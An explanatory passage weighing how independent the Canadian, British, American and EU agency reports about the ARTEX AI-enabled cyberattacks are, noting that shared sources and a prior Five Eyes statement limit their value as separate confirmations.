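The Canadian, British and American agencies work closely together. Canada's Cyber Centre contributed to the CISA alert, which refers readers to the Cyber Centre's advisory of 21 November, the NCSC's post, the FBI's warning, and blog posts from Google and Microsoft. A mistake in one of these documents could therefore spread to several others.

The agencies also agreed on much of their message before ARTEX was public. In June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, signed a joint statement saying that AI "accelerates the speed, scale, and sophistication" of threats and leaves less time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. They called their partnership "deep and transparent" and stressed the importance of sharing threat information. When Canada wrote in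 November that AI leaves organisations less time to respond, it was repeating a point its agency had endorsed months before the attack.

If the town with the campsite website and two of its neighbours all announced that an AI agent had attacked them, but all three had asked the same technician, the announcements would be one person's opinion rather than three separate findings. If he was wrong about one town, he could easily be wrong about the others for the same reason.

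CISA responds to incidents in the United States and the NCSC hears from British victims, so the two agencies have partly separate sources. Their agreement is good evidence that attackers were using these tools against governments in autumn 2026. CERT-EU works for institutions outside the Five Eyes, so its reported identification of ARTEX is probably the finding least influenced by the Canadian, British and American agencies.

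A more useful second opinion on the Canadian attack would come from someone outside the government who had examined its logs. None of Canada's foreign partners has publicly offered one.
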